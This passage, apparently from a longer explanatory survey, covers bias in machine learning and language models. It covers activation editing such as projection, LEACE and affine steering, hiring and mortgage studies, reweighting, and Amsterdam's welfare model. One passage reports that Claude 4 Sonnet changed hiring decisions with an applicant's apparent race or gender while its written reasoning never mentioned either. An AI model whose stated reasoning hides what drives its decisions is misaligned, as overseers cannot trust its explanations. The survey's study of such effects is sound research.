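Taken at face value, the experiment shows that Gemma 3 contains information about race that can change a mortgage decision when someone amplifies it. It does not show that this information changes decisions in ordinary use, where the model treated the two groups alike. Cook and Kazinnik's experiment with steering mortgage rates is better evidence about ordinary use, because their models showed a racial gap without any intervention, and shifting the race vector reduced it.

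### Encoding an attribute and using it

A model encodes an attribute if someone can read it from the activations. It uses the attribute in a task if the attribute affects the answer. A chatbot that answers questions about Howard University has to encode that Howard is historically Black, but that information should not affect a graduate's interest rate.

Researchers have disagreed about how closely a model's internal bias is related to bias in its outputs. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) concludes from earlier research that measures of internal bias are not enough to predict output bias. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that biases in a model before post-training can carry over to later tasks. Bouchouchi and colleagues found a strong correlation between internal and output bias, and suggest that earlier studies missed it because they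 used different prompts to measure each. They measured only gender bias, in English.

*Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) examined the difference with race and ethnicity. The researchers asked three open models to infer a patient's race from sentences in real clinical notes that mentioned the patient's language or country of origin but not their race. Llama 3.1 labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. The researchers then looked for neurons (individual units within a layer) whose effect on the output was linked to words for each group.

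High neuron activity was a poor guide to what Llama used when it wrongly labeled notes "Asian". One set of neurons was linked to direct terms such as "Asian", and another to indirect ones such as names of Asian countries. The second set was more active when the model made these mistakes, but forcing it strongly negative left some of the errors. Doing the same to the first set removed the label from all the misclassified notes.

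At the intervention's highest strength, 63 percent of Qwen's responses fell outside the permitted answers, which supports the worry about strong steering. The correction was tested only on notes that the models had got wrong, so it might cause new errors for Asian patients whom the models had labelled correctly.

Hu and colleagues conclude that encoding race is not in itself a problem, and that bias arises when a model uses the information where it is irrelevant. They also found that this information was spread over many neurons and differed between models. If an auditor switches off a few neurons and sees no effect, the model may still be using information about race carried by other neurons.

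### A female association and a male answer

The association inside a model can even be the opposite of its answer. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested four models that work with both pictures and text, using more than 800 pictures of people at work whose faces and other signs of gender were hidden. When asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost always gave neutral answers such as "the person is arranging flowers".

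When the researchers made the models guess "male" or "female", they mostly answered "male", even for jobs that women usually do. About 92 percent of American hairdressers are women, but the four models labelled 88 to 97 percent of the hairdressers in the pictures as men. In the models' middle layers, activations for these pictures were closer to words such as "woman" and "mother", but this female association weakened sharply before the output. Male associations, such as those for pictures of firefighters, lasted to the end.

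Post-training did not create this pattern. In the one model that Marin-Llobet and colleagues also tested without post-training, the female association weakened in the same way, though less. So the neutral answers to open questions did hide something, as Gonen and Goldberg's argument would suggest, but part of it was a tendency to treat workers as men by default. Deleting gender from the activations would not have fixed that, because the models guessed "female" less often when the researchers removed a gender direction from the middle layers.

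This study mainly measures how close vectors are to each other, which does not prove that they influence the answer. Marin-Llobet and colleagues therefore also added a female direction to the activations. This changed a male guess to a female one, while adding a matched random vector did not. The mortgage study lacked this kind of control. Marin-Llobet and colleagues still cannot say exactly how the late layers suppress the female association.

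Forced guesses are rare in practice, but some systems for image search, ranking and screening use a model's vectors directly, without generating an answer. Post-training that only changes the answers would not protect people from bias there. The study did not test such a system, so how often this happens is unknown.

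## Editing a model's internal representations

Developers can also correct the vectors themselves, either by training a model to encode people differently or by editing a trained model's activations while it runs.

### Training a model to hide group membership

Richard Zemel and others proposed learned fair representations in 2013. Their method replaces each person's data with the probabilities that the person matches each of several prototypes, or typical profiles. For every prototype *k*, training aims for

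P(*k* | group A) = P(*k* | group B)

while keeping enough information to predict the outcome. A lender could then train any model it liked on the prototypes. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, quote Zemel's hope that this would "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier".

Later researchers mostly used adversarial training, which Zhao and Gordon (2019) describe in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. One neural network predicts the outcome, and a second, the adversary, tries to work out each person's group from the first network's activations. The first network learns to minimise

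its own error − ρ × the adversary's error

so it improves when the adversary fails. A larger ρ puts more weight on hiding the group.

### Removing a direction from the activations

Retraining a large language model is expensive, so researchers often edit its activations instead. Projection, which researchers had already used on word vectors, removes the part of each activation *h* that lies along a direction *u*, a vector of length 1 that separates the groups:

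*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*

Here *h* · *u* measures how far *h* extends in the direction *u*.

If *u* comes from a classifier trained to recognise the group, one projection is often not enough, because a new classifier can find the group along another direction. *Null It Out* (2020) therefore trains a classifier, removes its direction, trains another on what remains, and repeats. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection along the difference between the two groups' average vectors hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of the older method, and disturbed the other relationships between words less.

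The averages matter because of a mathematical result. If both groups have the same average activation, no linear predictor of group membership can have a lower expected error, by the usual measures, than one that gives everybody the same prediction. *LEACE* (2023) provides a formula that meets this condition with the smallest possible change to the activations:

*h*′ = *h* − Σ^(1/2) *P* Σ^(−1/2) (*h* − μ)

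In this formula, μ is the average activation and Σ describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) rescales the activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and equally variable. *P* then picks out the part along the group difference, and Σ^(1/2) reverses the rescaling. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the formula reduces to simple projection along the difference in averages when the activations already average zero and need no rescaling.

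Affine editing sets the component along *u* to a chosen value *b* instead of zero:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u* − *b*)*u*

*b* is usually the midpoint between the two groups' averages along *u*. Suppose activations have two coordinates, group A averages (3, 1), and group B averages (1, 1). The groups differ only in the first coordinate, so *u* = (1, 0) and *b* = (3 + 1)/2 = 2.

| | Group A average | Group B average | One applicant |
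|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (3.5, 0.8) |
| After projection | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.8) |
| After affine editing | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 0.8) |

Both edits make the averages equal. But projection sets the first coordinate to 0, outside the range between the two averages, and the model may behave unpredictably with a value that rarely occurs.

If the groups were equal in size and the coordinates were uncorrelated, LEACE would also move the applicant to (2, 0.8). If the first coordinate rose by 0.5 on average for each increase of 1 in the second, LEACE would move the applicant to (1.9, 0.8), because it keeps the part of the first coordinate that the second predicts.

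### Realistic hiring prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested affine editing on hiring decisions. They took real résumés from people in information technology, changed the names to suggest different races and genders, and asked language models whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

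With simple prompts, the instructions worked, and the racial gap in interview rates was about 2 percentage points or less in all four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap in Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any setting, averaged over the four instructions, was 12 points.

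The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to reason in writing before answering, but returned when they were also told to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. It was not evident in their reasoning. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, but neither appeared in its reasoning.

Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's text caused the bias, but the gaps remained about as large after they deleted it. Most of the recent models that Gao and colleagues tested also favoured Black names, the reverse of the historical pattern in hiring.

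To build their edit, Karvonen and Marks used the same collection of invented decisions by Tamkin and others that Christian and Mazor later adapted. They carried out four steps in each layer:

1. They averaged the activations for each group, such as those for Black and for White people.
2. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction for race and another for gender.
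3. They calculated the midpoint *b* for each direction.
4. While the model read a résumé, they moved every activation to both midpoints.

The edit reduced the gaps in the open models to less than 1 point in most settings and less than 2.5 points in all of them. When given no names, so that alumni networks were the only clue to race, the models favoured applicants in the networks of Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those in the networks of Georgetown or Emory. An edit derived from other data, without such college clues, shrank this gap too, which suggests that the models were responding to race and not just to the colleges' prestige.

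Karvonen and Marks measured the cost in general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

| Model | MMLU score before | MMLU score after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

Projection to zero would have cost more. In early trials it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

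Unlike separate cut-offs, the edit applies the same formula to everyone, so an employer can use it without knowing any applicant's race. It also works whichever group the model favours. But it requires access to the model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks could not try it on the commercial models. Their study compared only Black with White applicants and men with women, and its prompts lacked detailed job descriptions. A small average gap can also hide individual decisions that still depend on an applicant's name, as it did with GPT-5.4-mini.

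### Edits that transfer less well

An earlier edit worked less reliably. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) asked two small models to decide on invented university and job applications. Google's Gemma 2B favoured White and Asian names. Telling it that discrimination was illegal made the bias worse, and several other instructions made it reject everyone.

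Nguyen and Tan then searched all 18 layers of Gemma for the part of the activations that best represented race. Copying this part from one applicant to another should have the same effect on the decision as swapping their names. The best one for admissions took up 500 of the 2,048 dimensions in layer 10, and copying it worked in 85 percent of tests. They tried both replacing this part with its average over all applicants and removing it.

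| Gemma's admission rate | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 58.0% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 62.0% |
| Race part averaged | 59.5% | 62.8% | 61.8% | 57.5% |
| Race part removed | 61.3% | 63.8% | 64.5% | 62.3% |

In the admissions task, averaging cut measured bias by 57 percent but also turned a 12-point advantage for White applicants over Black ones into a 5-point disadvantage. Removal did better on admissions, but it made the model reject everyone in the hiring task, where averaging cut bias by 38 percent.

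Editing the part of the representation that Nguyen and Tan found for admissions also reduced bias in hiring. But when they presented the admissions data as a bulleted list, averaging cut the acceptance rate from 41 percent to 4 percent. Karvonen and Marks knew of this problem and tested their edit on prompts unlike those they had used to build it. Their models were at least six times as large as Nguyen and Tan's, and they changed one direction per attribute in every layer, while Nguyen and Tan changed 500 dimensions in one layer. The studies differ in too many ways to establish which choice made Karvonen and Marks's edit transfer better.

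Ding, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *UGID*, changed the model's weights instead. They trained Llama 3 8B on ten pairs of texts about occupations, with the texts in each pair differing only in gendered words such as "he" and "she". The training penalised differences between the two versions in activations and in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word draws on earlier ones. They used six further pairs, such as "king" and "queen", to teach the model to keep gender where it is part of a word's meaning.

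On a measure of gender bias where 1 is neutral, the model's score went from 7.14 to 0.94. The average distance between its activations for the two versions fell from 5.20 to 0.06. However, the training also included an output penalty that pushed the probabilities of "he" and "she" together. When Ding and colleagues kept this penalty but dropped those on activations and attention, the bias score was 1.03, although the distance between the activations was still 5.22. Changing the model's internal representations therefore added little to the fairness of its answers, at least on prompts like those used in training. It could still matter for systems that use the activations directly.

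An edit close to the output has the opposite weakness, because it leaves the vectors in all earlier layers unchanged. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) find the neurons that contribute most to stereotyped predictions and, without retraining the model, fix their values just before it chooses its next word.

### Adding awareness of race

Sun and colleagues found cases in which a model became less biased when it registered race more, contrary to the assumption behind erasure. They used two kinds of prompts to compare Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. In the explicit prompts, they asked the model whether it agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". In the implicit prompts, they asked it to pair the words itself.

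| Share of biased answers | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit prompts | 64.1% | 91.4% |

For implicit prompts, 50 percent would mean no bias. Post-training made the model reject stereotypes when asked about them but produce more of them when pairing words.

But "black" and "white" are also colours. When Sun and colleagues made clear that the words meant colours, the post-trained model gave biased answers 93.6 percent of the time, almost the same as with the original prompts. When they replaced the words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the figure was 38.5 percent, below the neutral level. The ambiguity therefore seems to explain most of the high score after post-training, so that score is not good evidence that post-training makes a model more likely to associate Black people with guns or guilt. It would also be a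 poor guide to how the model treats job applicants with different names.

Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. This makes sense for text that people will read, since readers may take offence however the model represents "black" internally.

Activations in the smaller Llama 3 8B support the same explanation. The post-trained version represented "black" and "white" in the implicit prompts much as it did when the words clearly meant colours. The version without post-training represented the racial and colour meanings about equally. Sun and colleagues suggest that safety training takes effect only once a model represents a prompt as being about race.

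They tested this by making the smaller model more aware of race. Inserting activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" cut its implicit bias from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. Fine-tuning it on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" referred to race cut the figure to 42.4 percent. The changes also turned a question about colours into a question about people, which may also explain these results.

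A test with questions about people's race or ethnicity is more convincing, because confusion with colours is a less likely explanation here. The share of biased answers fell from 46.5 to 26.4 percent when Sun and colleagues fine-tuned only the earlier layers. The fine-tuned model failed to give a clear answer in 3.7 percent of cases, up from 0.7 percent. Fine-tuning only the later layers raised that share to 17.4 percent and reduced the bias less.

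Erasure suits decisions in which race should play no part but a test has shown that it does, such as choosing whom to interview. Added awareness is better for tasks in which the model could miss that race is relevant, or needs information about race to answer well, such as advising someone who has experienced discrimination. If Sun and colleagues are right about safety training, erasing race throughout a general-purpose chatbot could even weaken its safeguards. MMLU would probably not detect that loss, because it tests knowledge.

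### What erasure leaves behind and what it destroys

When two groups have equal averages, linear predictors cannot tell them apart, but nonlinear ones may. In the two-coordinate example, affine editing gives everyone the same first coordinate. Suppose the second coordinate is always 1 in group A, while in group B it is 0 for half the people and 2 for the other half. Both groups average 1, but a neural network can learn to identify every person's group by checking whether the coordinate equals 1.

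*Shielded Representations* (2023) trains a neural network to detect the protected attribute in a model's internal vectors, shifts each vector until that network can no longer distinguish the groups, and repeats the process. A different network might still detect traces of the attribute.

Erasure can also remove information that a task needs. A doctor has to consider a patient's sex when assessing some symptoms, and a question about who could vote in 1900 can't be answered correctly without considering sex and race. When Ding and colleagues used their method against regional stereotypes, it removed almost all the measured bias, but accuracy on the terms whose meaning it was supposed to protect fell from 100 to 50 percent.

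Even a perfect linear method faces a conflict when the attribute is associated with the outcome. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from 19,237 chest X-rays. A hospital wants to share vectors that help detect a collapsed lung without revealing which patients had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. About 88 percent of the X-rays with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of those without a tube.

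Suppose a linear score for the disease averages *m* in healthy lungs and *m* + *d* in collapsed ones, whether or not there is a tube. Its average is then *m* + 0.88*d* for images with a tube and *m* + 0.11*d* for the rest. LEACE forces these averages to be equal, which leaves two possibilities:

- *d* is zero, so the score no longer separates healthy lungs from collapsed ones on average.
- The score depends on the tube even among images with the same diagnosis, so it still reveals something about the tube.

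In the experiments, LEACE made the disease harder to detect, and a model could still tell which images with the same diagnosis showed tubes. He and colleagues therefore modified LEACE to equalise the averages separately for each diagnosis, which recovered most of the lost accuracy.

The same conflict arises with race in lending, but it is milder when base rates are closer. With repayment rates of 80 and 70 percent, the two averages differ by only 0.1*d*. A lender could also equalise the averages separately for people who repaid and people who defaulted, but it would need reliable repayment records for both groups.

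### Representations for tasks not yet chosen

Zemel and others hoped that a developer could clean the data once and let others use it for any purpose. But Lechner and colleagues proved that no useful representation can guarantee demographic parity for every population. Suppose a rule based on the cleaned data approves some members of group A and refuses some members of group B. If a new bank branch received applications only from those people, it would approve everyone from group A and no one from group B, although neither the data nor the rule had changed.

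Knowing the population does not solve the problem for equal error rates. Lechner and colleagues considered two different tasks, such as predicting who will repay a loan and who will finish a degree, where the groups' base rates differ in at least one. They proved that no representation can allow perfect predictions for both tasks while ensuring that every possible classifier has equal error rates in both.

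These guarantees are demanding because they must hold even against someone who deliberately looks for a discriminatory rule. Earlier studies reported success because their designers knew the population in which they would measure fairness. *Fair Representation* (2021) has a more optimistic result. It shows that a representation can guarantee several kinds of fairness approximately, even for unknown tasks, but can guarantee all of them exactly only when the groups have equal base rates. So a bank that edits a model for one kind of loan can still test whether the edit works for its own applicants, but it must test again when the applicants or the task change.

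### The cost of equal approval rates

Zhao and Gordon proved a limit on accuracy that applies wherever a developer makes the correction. Suppose a share *p*A of group A and *p*B of group B would repay, and the lender approves the same share *q* of both. If *q* differs from *p*A, some decisions in group A must be wrong, because the number of approvals does not match the number of people who would repay. The error rate in group A is therefore at least |*p*A − *q*|, and in group B at least |*p*B − *q*|. Wherever *q* lies, these two distances add up to at least the distance between *p*A and *p*B:

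error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |*p*A − *p*B|

If a lender approves two groups at the same rate, and their repayment rates are 80 and 70 percent, its error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 10 percentage points. If it approves 75 percent of each group, for example, it makes at least five mistakes per 100 applicants in each. The proof uses only the decisions, so it applies equally to separate cut-offs, adversarial training and edited activations. If the approval rates still differ, the minimum falls by the size of the gap.

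In practice, the loss of accuracy can be small. Zhao and Gordon used adversarial training on 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. In the data, 31.0 percent of men and 11.3 percent of women earned that much.

| Weight on hiding gender (ρ) | Gap in positive predictions | Sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 18.9 points | 27.5 points |
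| 1 | 11.3 points | 28.6 points |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 29.5 points |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 36.0 points |

Raising ρ to 5 removed most of the gap and added only 2 points to the combined error rates, because the original model already made more mistakes than the theorem requires. Raising it to 50 added another 6.5 points of error but hardly narrowed the gap further.

The theorem counts any disagreement with the target as an error, so biased records overstate how much error equal approval rates require. In the first lending example, 80 and 70 percent of the two groups would repay, but the old files show 80 and 65 percent. If a lender approves both groups at the same rate, their error rates must add up to at least 15 percentage points when measured against the files, but only 10 when measured against who would actually repay.

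## Repairing training data and whether the repair survives

If biased records cause a model's disparity, a developer can repair the records before training. The developer can collect missing data, give some records more weight than others, rewrite text, adjust the inputs, or replace a flawed target, as in the health-cost case. But many models go through further training after the repair, which may bring the disparity back.

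### Collecting missing data

A developer may need more records, more complete records or the outcomes of people whom the institution refused. To get those outcomes, a lender can approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. In the earlier table of scores, 40 percent of the applicants who scored 0.4 would have repaid, but the lender could not know this. If it lent to 50 of them at random, about 20 would repay. The lender would learn the rate but would have to absorb the losses from about 30 defaults.

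Arnold and colleagues describe the same idea for bail in their 2024 study. They had no such experiment, so they again extrapolated from New York's most lenient judges, some of whom released at least 85 percent of defendants.

### Reweighting

Reweighting leaves every record as it is but changes how much each one counts in training. A standard formula gives a record from group *a* with outcome *y* this weight:

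*w*(*a*, *y*) = *P*(*a*) × *P*(*y*) / *P*(*a*, *y*)

*P*(*a*) is the group's share of all records, *P*(*y*) is the share with that outcome, and *P*(*a*, *y*) is the share with both. The weight compares how common the combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated with how common it actually is. For the loan officers who approved 80 of 100 applicants from group A and 50 of 100 from group B, it works out as follows:

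| Group and decision | Records | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, approved | 80 | 0.5 × 0.65 / 0.40 = 0.81 | 65 |
| A, refused | 20 | 0.5 × 0.35 / 0.10 = 1.75 | 35 |
| B, approved | 50 | 0.5 × 0.65 / 0.25 = 1.30 | 65 |
| B, refused | 50 | 0.5 × 0.35 / 0.25 = 0.70 | 35 |

After weighting, both groups have an approval rate of 65 percent. Weighting can succeed where deleting the protected attribute failed. In the example where district and housing together predicted an applicant's group, deletion left a gap of 19 points. A model trained on the weighted records would give every applicant a 65 percent chance of approval, because the officers' decisions depended only on group membership and the weights cancel that dependence.

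Real decisions are rarely so simple. Suppose the officers approved people from group B only if they had large savings. The weights would make those approvals count more but would leave the double standard in place. A flexible model could still learn to require large savings only for people whose district and housing are typical of group B. The weights also close the whole gap in approval rates, although 80 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B would repay. A lender that wanted its approvals to reflect that difference would need other weights.

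### Swapping group terms in text

In text data, developers can add a copy of each sentence with the group terms swapped, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. If a collection has 90 sentences that call a nurse "she" and ten that call a nurse "he", adding the copies results in 100 of each.

The method depends on a complete list of terms. If the list contains only pronouns, "She is a nurse and a mother of two" becomes "He is a nurse and a mother of two". Some swaps also create false sentences, such as one giving the year men won the vote in a country where they always had it. Swapping cannot help when the wording itself reveals the group, as in African American English, because there may be no single term to swap.

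### Removing differences between people with equal outcomes

An accurate record can carry past discrimination into a score, as felony convictions did for Black defendants in New York. Arnold and colleagues corrected the inputs to prevent this. For each input, they estimated this equation:

input = μ + Γ × (1 if the defendant is Black) + ψ × misconduct + remainder

Γ is the average difference in an input between Black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released. The researchers subtracted it from that input for every Black defendant. Suppose Γ is 0.5 for the number of convictions, and a model adds 4 points of risk for each conviction. The difference then adds an average of 0.5 × 4 = 2 points to Black defendants' scores. The correction removes those 2 points, so a Black defendant with three convictions is counted as having 2.5.

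More conventional adjustments remove the entire racial difference in an input, without holding misconduct constant. If misconduct rates differ between racial groups, these adjustments generally fail to equalise the inputs of equally risky people.

The uncorrected model used 12 inputs, nearly all of which raised Black defendants' scores. It estimated risk as 2.5 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The corrected model had no such gap, and its mean squared error (the average squared distance between prediction and outcome) was 12.1 percent lower. Arnold and colleagues describe this as a rare case in which removing a disparity also made predictions more accurate.

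The gain in accuracy came from correcting for which defendants the model had learned from, not from the fairness correction. The uncorrected model had learned only from defendants whom judges released. When the researchers estimated the same relationships for all defendants, the error fell by about 12.5 percent and the racial gap hardly changed. Removing the gap then raised the error slightly.

Subtracting the average gap from every Black defendant's score worked about as well as correcting the inputs, with similar accuracy. Correcting the inputs is more practical in one respect, because any linear model that uses them will be free of the gap. The output correction also works for nonlinear models. Both corrections require the court to know each defendant's race, and neither corrects for bias in arrests.

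### Why balancing one attribute is not enough

Reweighting and resampling can remove the correlation between a group and a label the developer knows about, but a model may still infer the group from something nobody labelled. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) tested this on imSitu and COCO, the two image datasets in which earlier research had measured amplification.

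They trained a classifier to guess whether a picture showed a man or a woman, using only the activity or objects that a model had predicted for it. Random guessing would be right half the time. They trained a second classifier on the correct labels, after adding random errors until those labels were as inaccurate as the model's predictions. They measured amplification as the difference between the two classifiers' accuracies.

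| Training data | Pictures | Gender guessed from labels with random errors | Gender guessed from predictions | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 |
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 |

In the balanced versions, each activity or object appeared about equally often with women and men. Balancing made the predictions reveal less about gender, especially for COCO, but the labels also revealed less, so amplification did not fall. The measure may overstate the problem, because one classifier received a numerical score for each possible label while the other received only yes or no.

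Wang and colleagues suggest that unlabelled features are responsible. Suppose the training pictures show equal numbers of women and men cooking, and children often appear in the cooking pictures without a label. The model may learn to treat children as a sign of cooking. If women appear with children more often than men do across the whole dataset, the model will wrongly label more women as cooking.

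Combinations of features can have the same effect, as district and housing did in the lending example. *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (Hirota, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) points out that a dataset can balance dogs, pizzas and couches individually by gender while the three together still indicate a man. Colours and the distance between people and objects can differ by gender too.

Hirota and colleagues therefore kept each scene and changed the person. They masked the people in each picture and had an image generator fill the gap 30 times with a woman and 30 times with a man. Image generators have biases too, such as giving women brighter clothes, so the researchers used filters to choose the version with a woman and the version with a man that best matched the description and kept the original objects and colours. They then trained models to recognise objects and tested them on real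 pictures. The table shows the results for one model.

| Training data | Accuracy score | Gender ratio | Extra gender information (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 66.4 | 6.3 | 13.4 |
| Rarer combinations repeated | 62.6 | 3.8 | 9.7 |
| Commoner combinations reduced | 58.3 | 2.0 | 12.2 |
| Original and generated pictures | 66.9 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| Generated pictures only | 66.0 | 1.1 | 7.5 |

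To calculate the gender ratio, the researchers hid the people in the test pictures and compared how often the model guessed each gender. A ratio of 1 means the surroundings did not push the model toward either gender. The last column measures how much more the model's predictions revealed about gender than the correct labels did.

The generated pictures reduced bias more than resampling did, with almost no loss of accuracy. Mixing them with the originals worked less well, perhaps because COCO contains more men than women. Most of the added pictures would then show women, so signs of editing could become a clue to gender. Even the best dataset left some extra gender information in the predictions.

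### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried reweighting on a system meant for real decisions. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants at home, and more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 variables, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode.

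Amsterdam wanted its welfare fraud model to wrongly flag the same share of applicants in each group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results, from tests the city ran for the journalists.

| First model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
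| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, in the second row, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western nationality. The disparity is reversed in the last row, where a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. The city also checked its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

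The city then reweighted the training data. Among applicants whom investigators had labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the others, it did the reverse. Afterwards the two groups had almost the same share of wrongful flags. The city stated in the Dutch government's algorithm register, on Overheid.nl, that Smart Check treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. But the model had become less fair to full-time parents, a group the city had not checked.

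In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. It also led to more investigations, though the city had wanted fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that warranted investigation. The city ended the pilot that November and went back to relying on caseworkers. It had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

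The cut-off explains part of the failure. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of welfare recipients. A cut-off chosen for the training data was therefore likely to flag too many people in the pilot. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off would have solved this, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

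The weights may have overcorrected, but both the model and the applicants changed between the first test and the pilot, so comparing the two results cannot show how much the weights contributed. The pilot was small, so chance may also have affected its result. Reweighting did not change the labels, and the city admitted that its staff's judgements of what deserved investigation were subjective.

### Repairs made before fine-tuning

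Smart Check learned only from the city's own data. Language models and many image models are instead pre-trained on a huge general dataset, then fine-tuned on a smaller one for a particular task. According to the bias transfer hypothesis, stereotypes a model learns in pre-training carry over into its decisions after fine-tuning. If this is true, repairing one pre-trained model could improve every system built on it.

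*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) tested the hypothesis on the 2019 language model RoBERTa. One task was to identify a person's occupation from an online biography without pronouns. Before fine-tuning, the researchers removed a gender direction from the model's word vectors at various strengths, which weakened the link between gender and occupation as intended. After fine-tuning, the model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. Even a version with no pre-training had almost the same disparities across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93.

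The fine-tuning data explained most of the disparity. When women's share of the biographies in an occupation was 10 percent higher, the model's success rate for women relative to men was 6.5 percent higher. But balancing women and men within each occupation hardly changed the results.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, ran similar tests on BERT, a closely related model, and found a repair that worked better. As before, balancing the biographies had little effect. They then searched for common words whose vectors were close to "he" or "she" and deleted the top 75 from the biographies. The gap shrank in every occupation, which suggests balancing had failed because the biographies still contained clues to gender.

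In a second task, detecting toxic comments, pre-training mattered more. Steed and colleagues deleted terms such as "gay" from the fine-tuning data, but the pre-trained model still classified "gay" on its own as toxic. In a model without pre-training, deleting every mention removed the original pattern of bias. The pre-trained model had probably learned the association from insults on the web, so cleaning the fine-tuning data did not remove it.

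### A repair that partly carried over

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, made their repair during an extra round of fine-tuning, in which they trained RoBERTa to detect hate speech and penalised it for relying on group terms such as "Muslim". They then fine-tuned it again on other posts without the penalty. The posts came from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

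The table adds up how far the false alarm rate for sentences with each group term differed from the overall rate. Lower scores are better.

| Training | Gab, then other Gab posts | Stormfront, then Gab | Gab, then Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final round only | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Both rounds, no penalty | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Both rounds, penalty in the first | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Final round only, with penalty | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

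When both rounds used Gab, the penalty accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement over a single round without it. When the rounds used different sites, the penalty accounted for less than a third, and the rest came from the extra training. Applying the penalty in the final round always worked best.

The repair lasted partly because the penalty also made the model's reliance on group terms less likely to change early in the next round of training. But in a test of gender bias in linking pronouns to people, that extra round increased the bias, and the repair offset only part of the increase.

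### When clean data leaves an old association in place

In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet and pre-trained an image model on the result. They then adapted the model to new tasks with no squares in the training pictures. Adding a square to a test picture still caused mistakes.

A linear model, which scores an input *x* as *w* · *x*, shows why this can happen. Each training step changes the weights *w* only by multiples of the training inputs:

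new *w* = old *w* − (*c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂ + …)

Suppose the square corresponds to a direction *v*, and *v* · *x* = 0 for every new picture *x*. Training on these pictures then leaves *w* · *v* unchanged, so the model responds to the square exactly as before. Clean data cannot correct that response because it contains no examples of the square.

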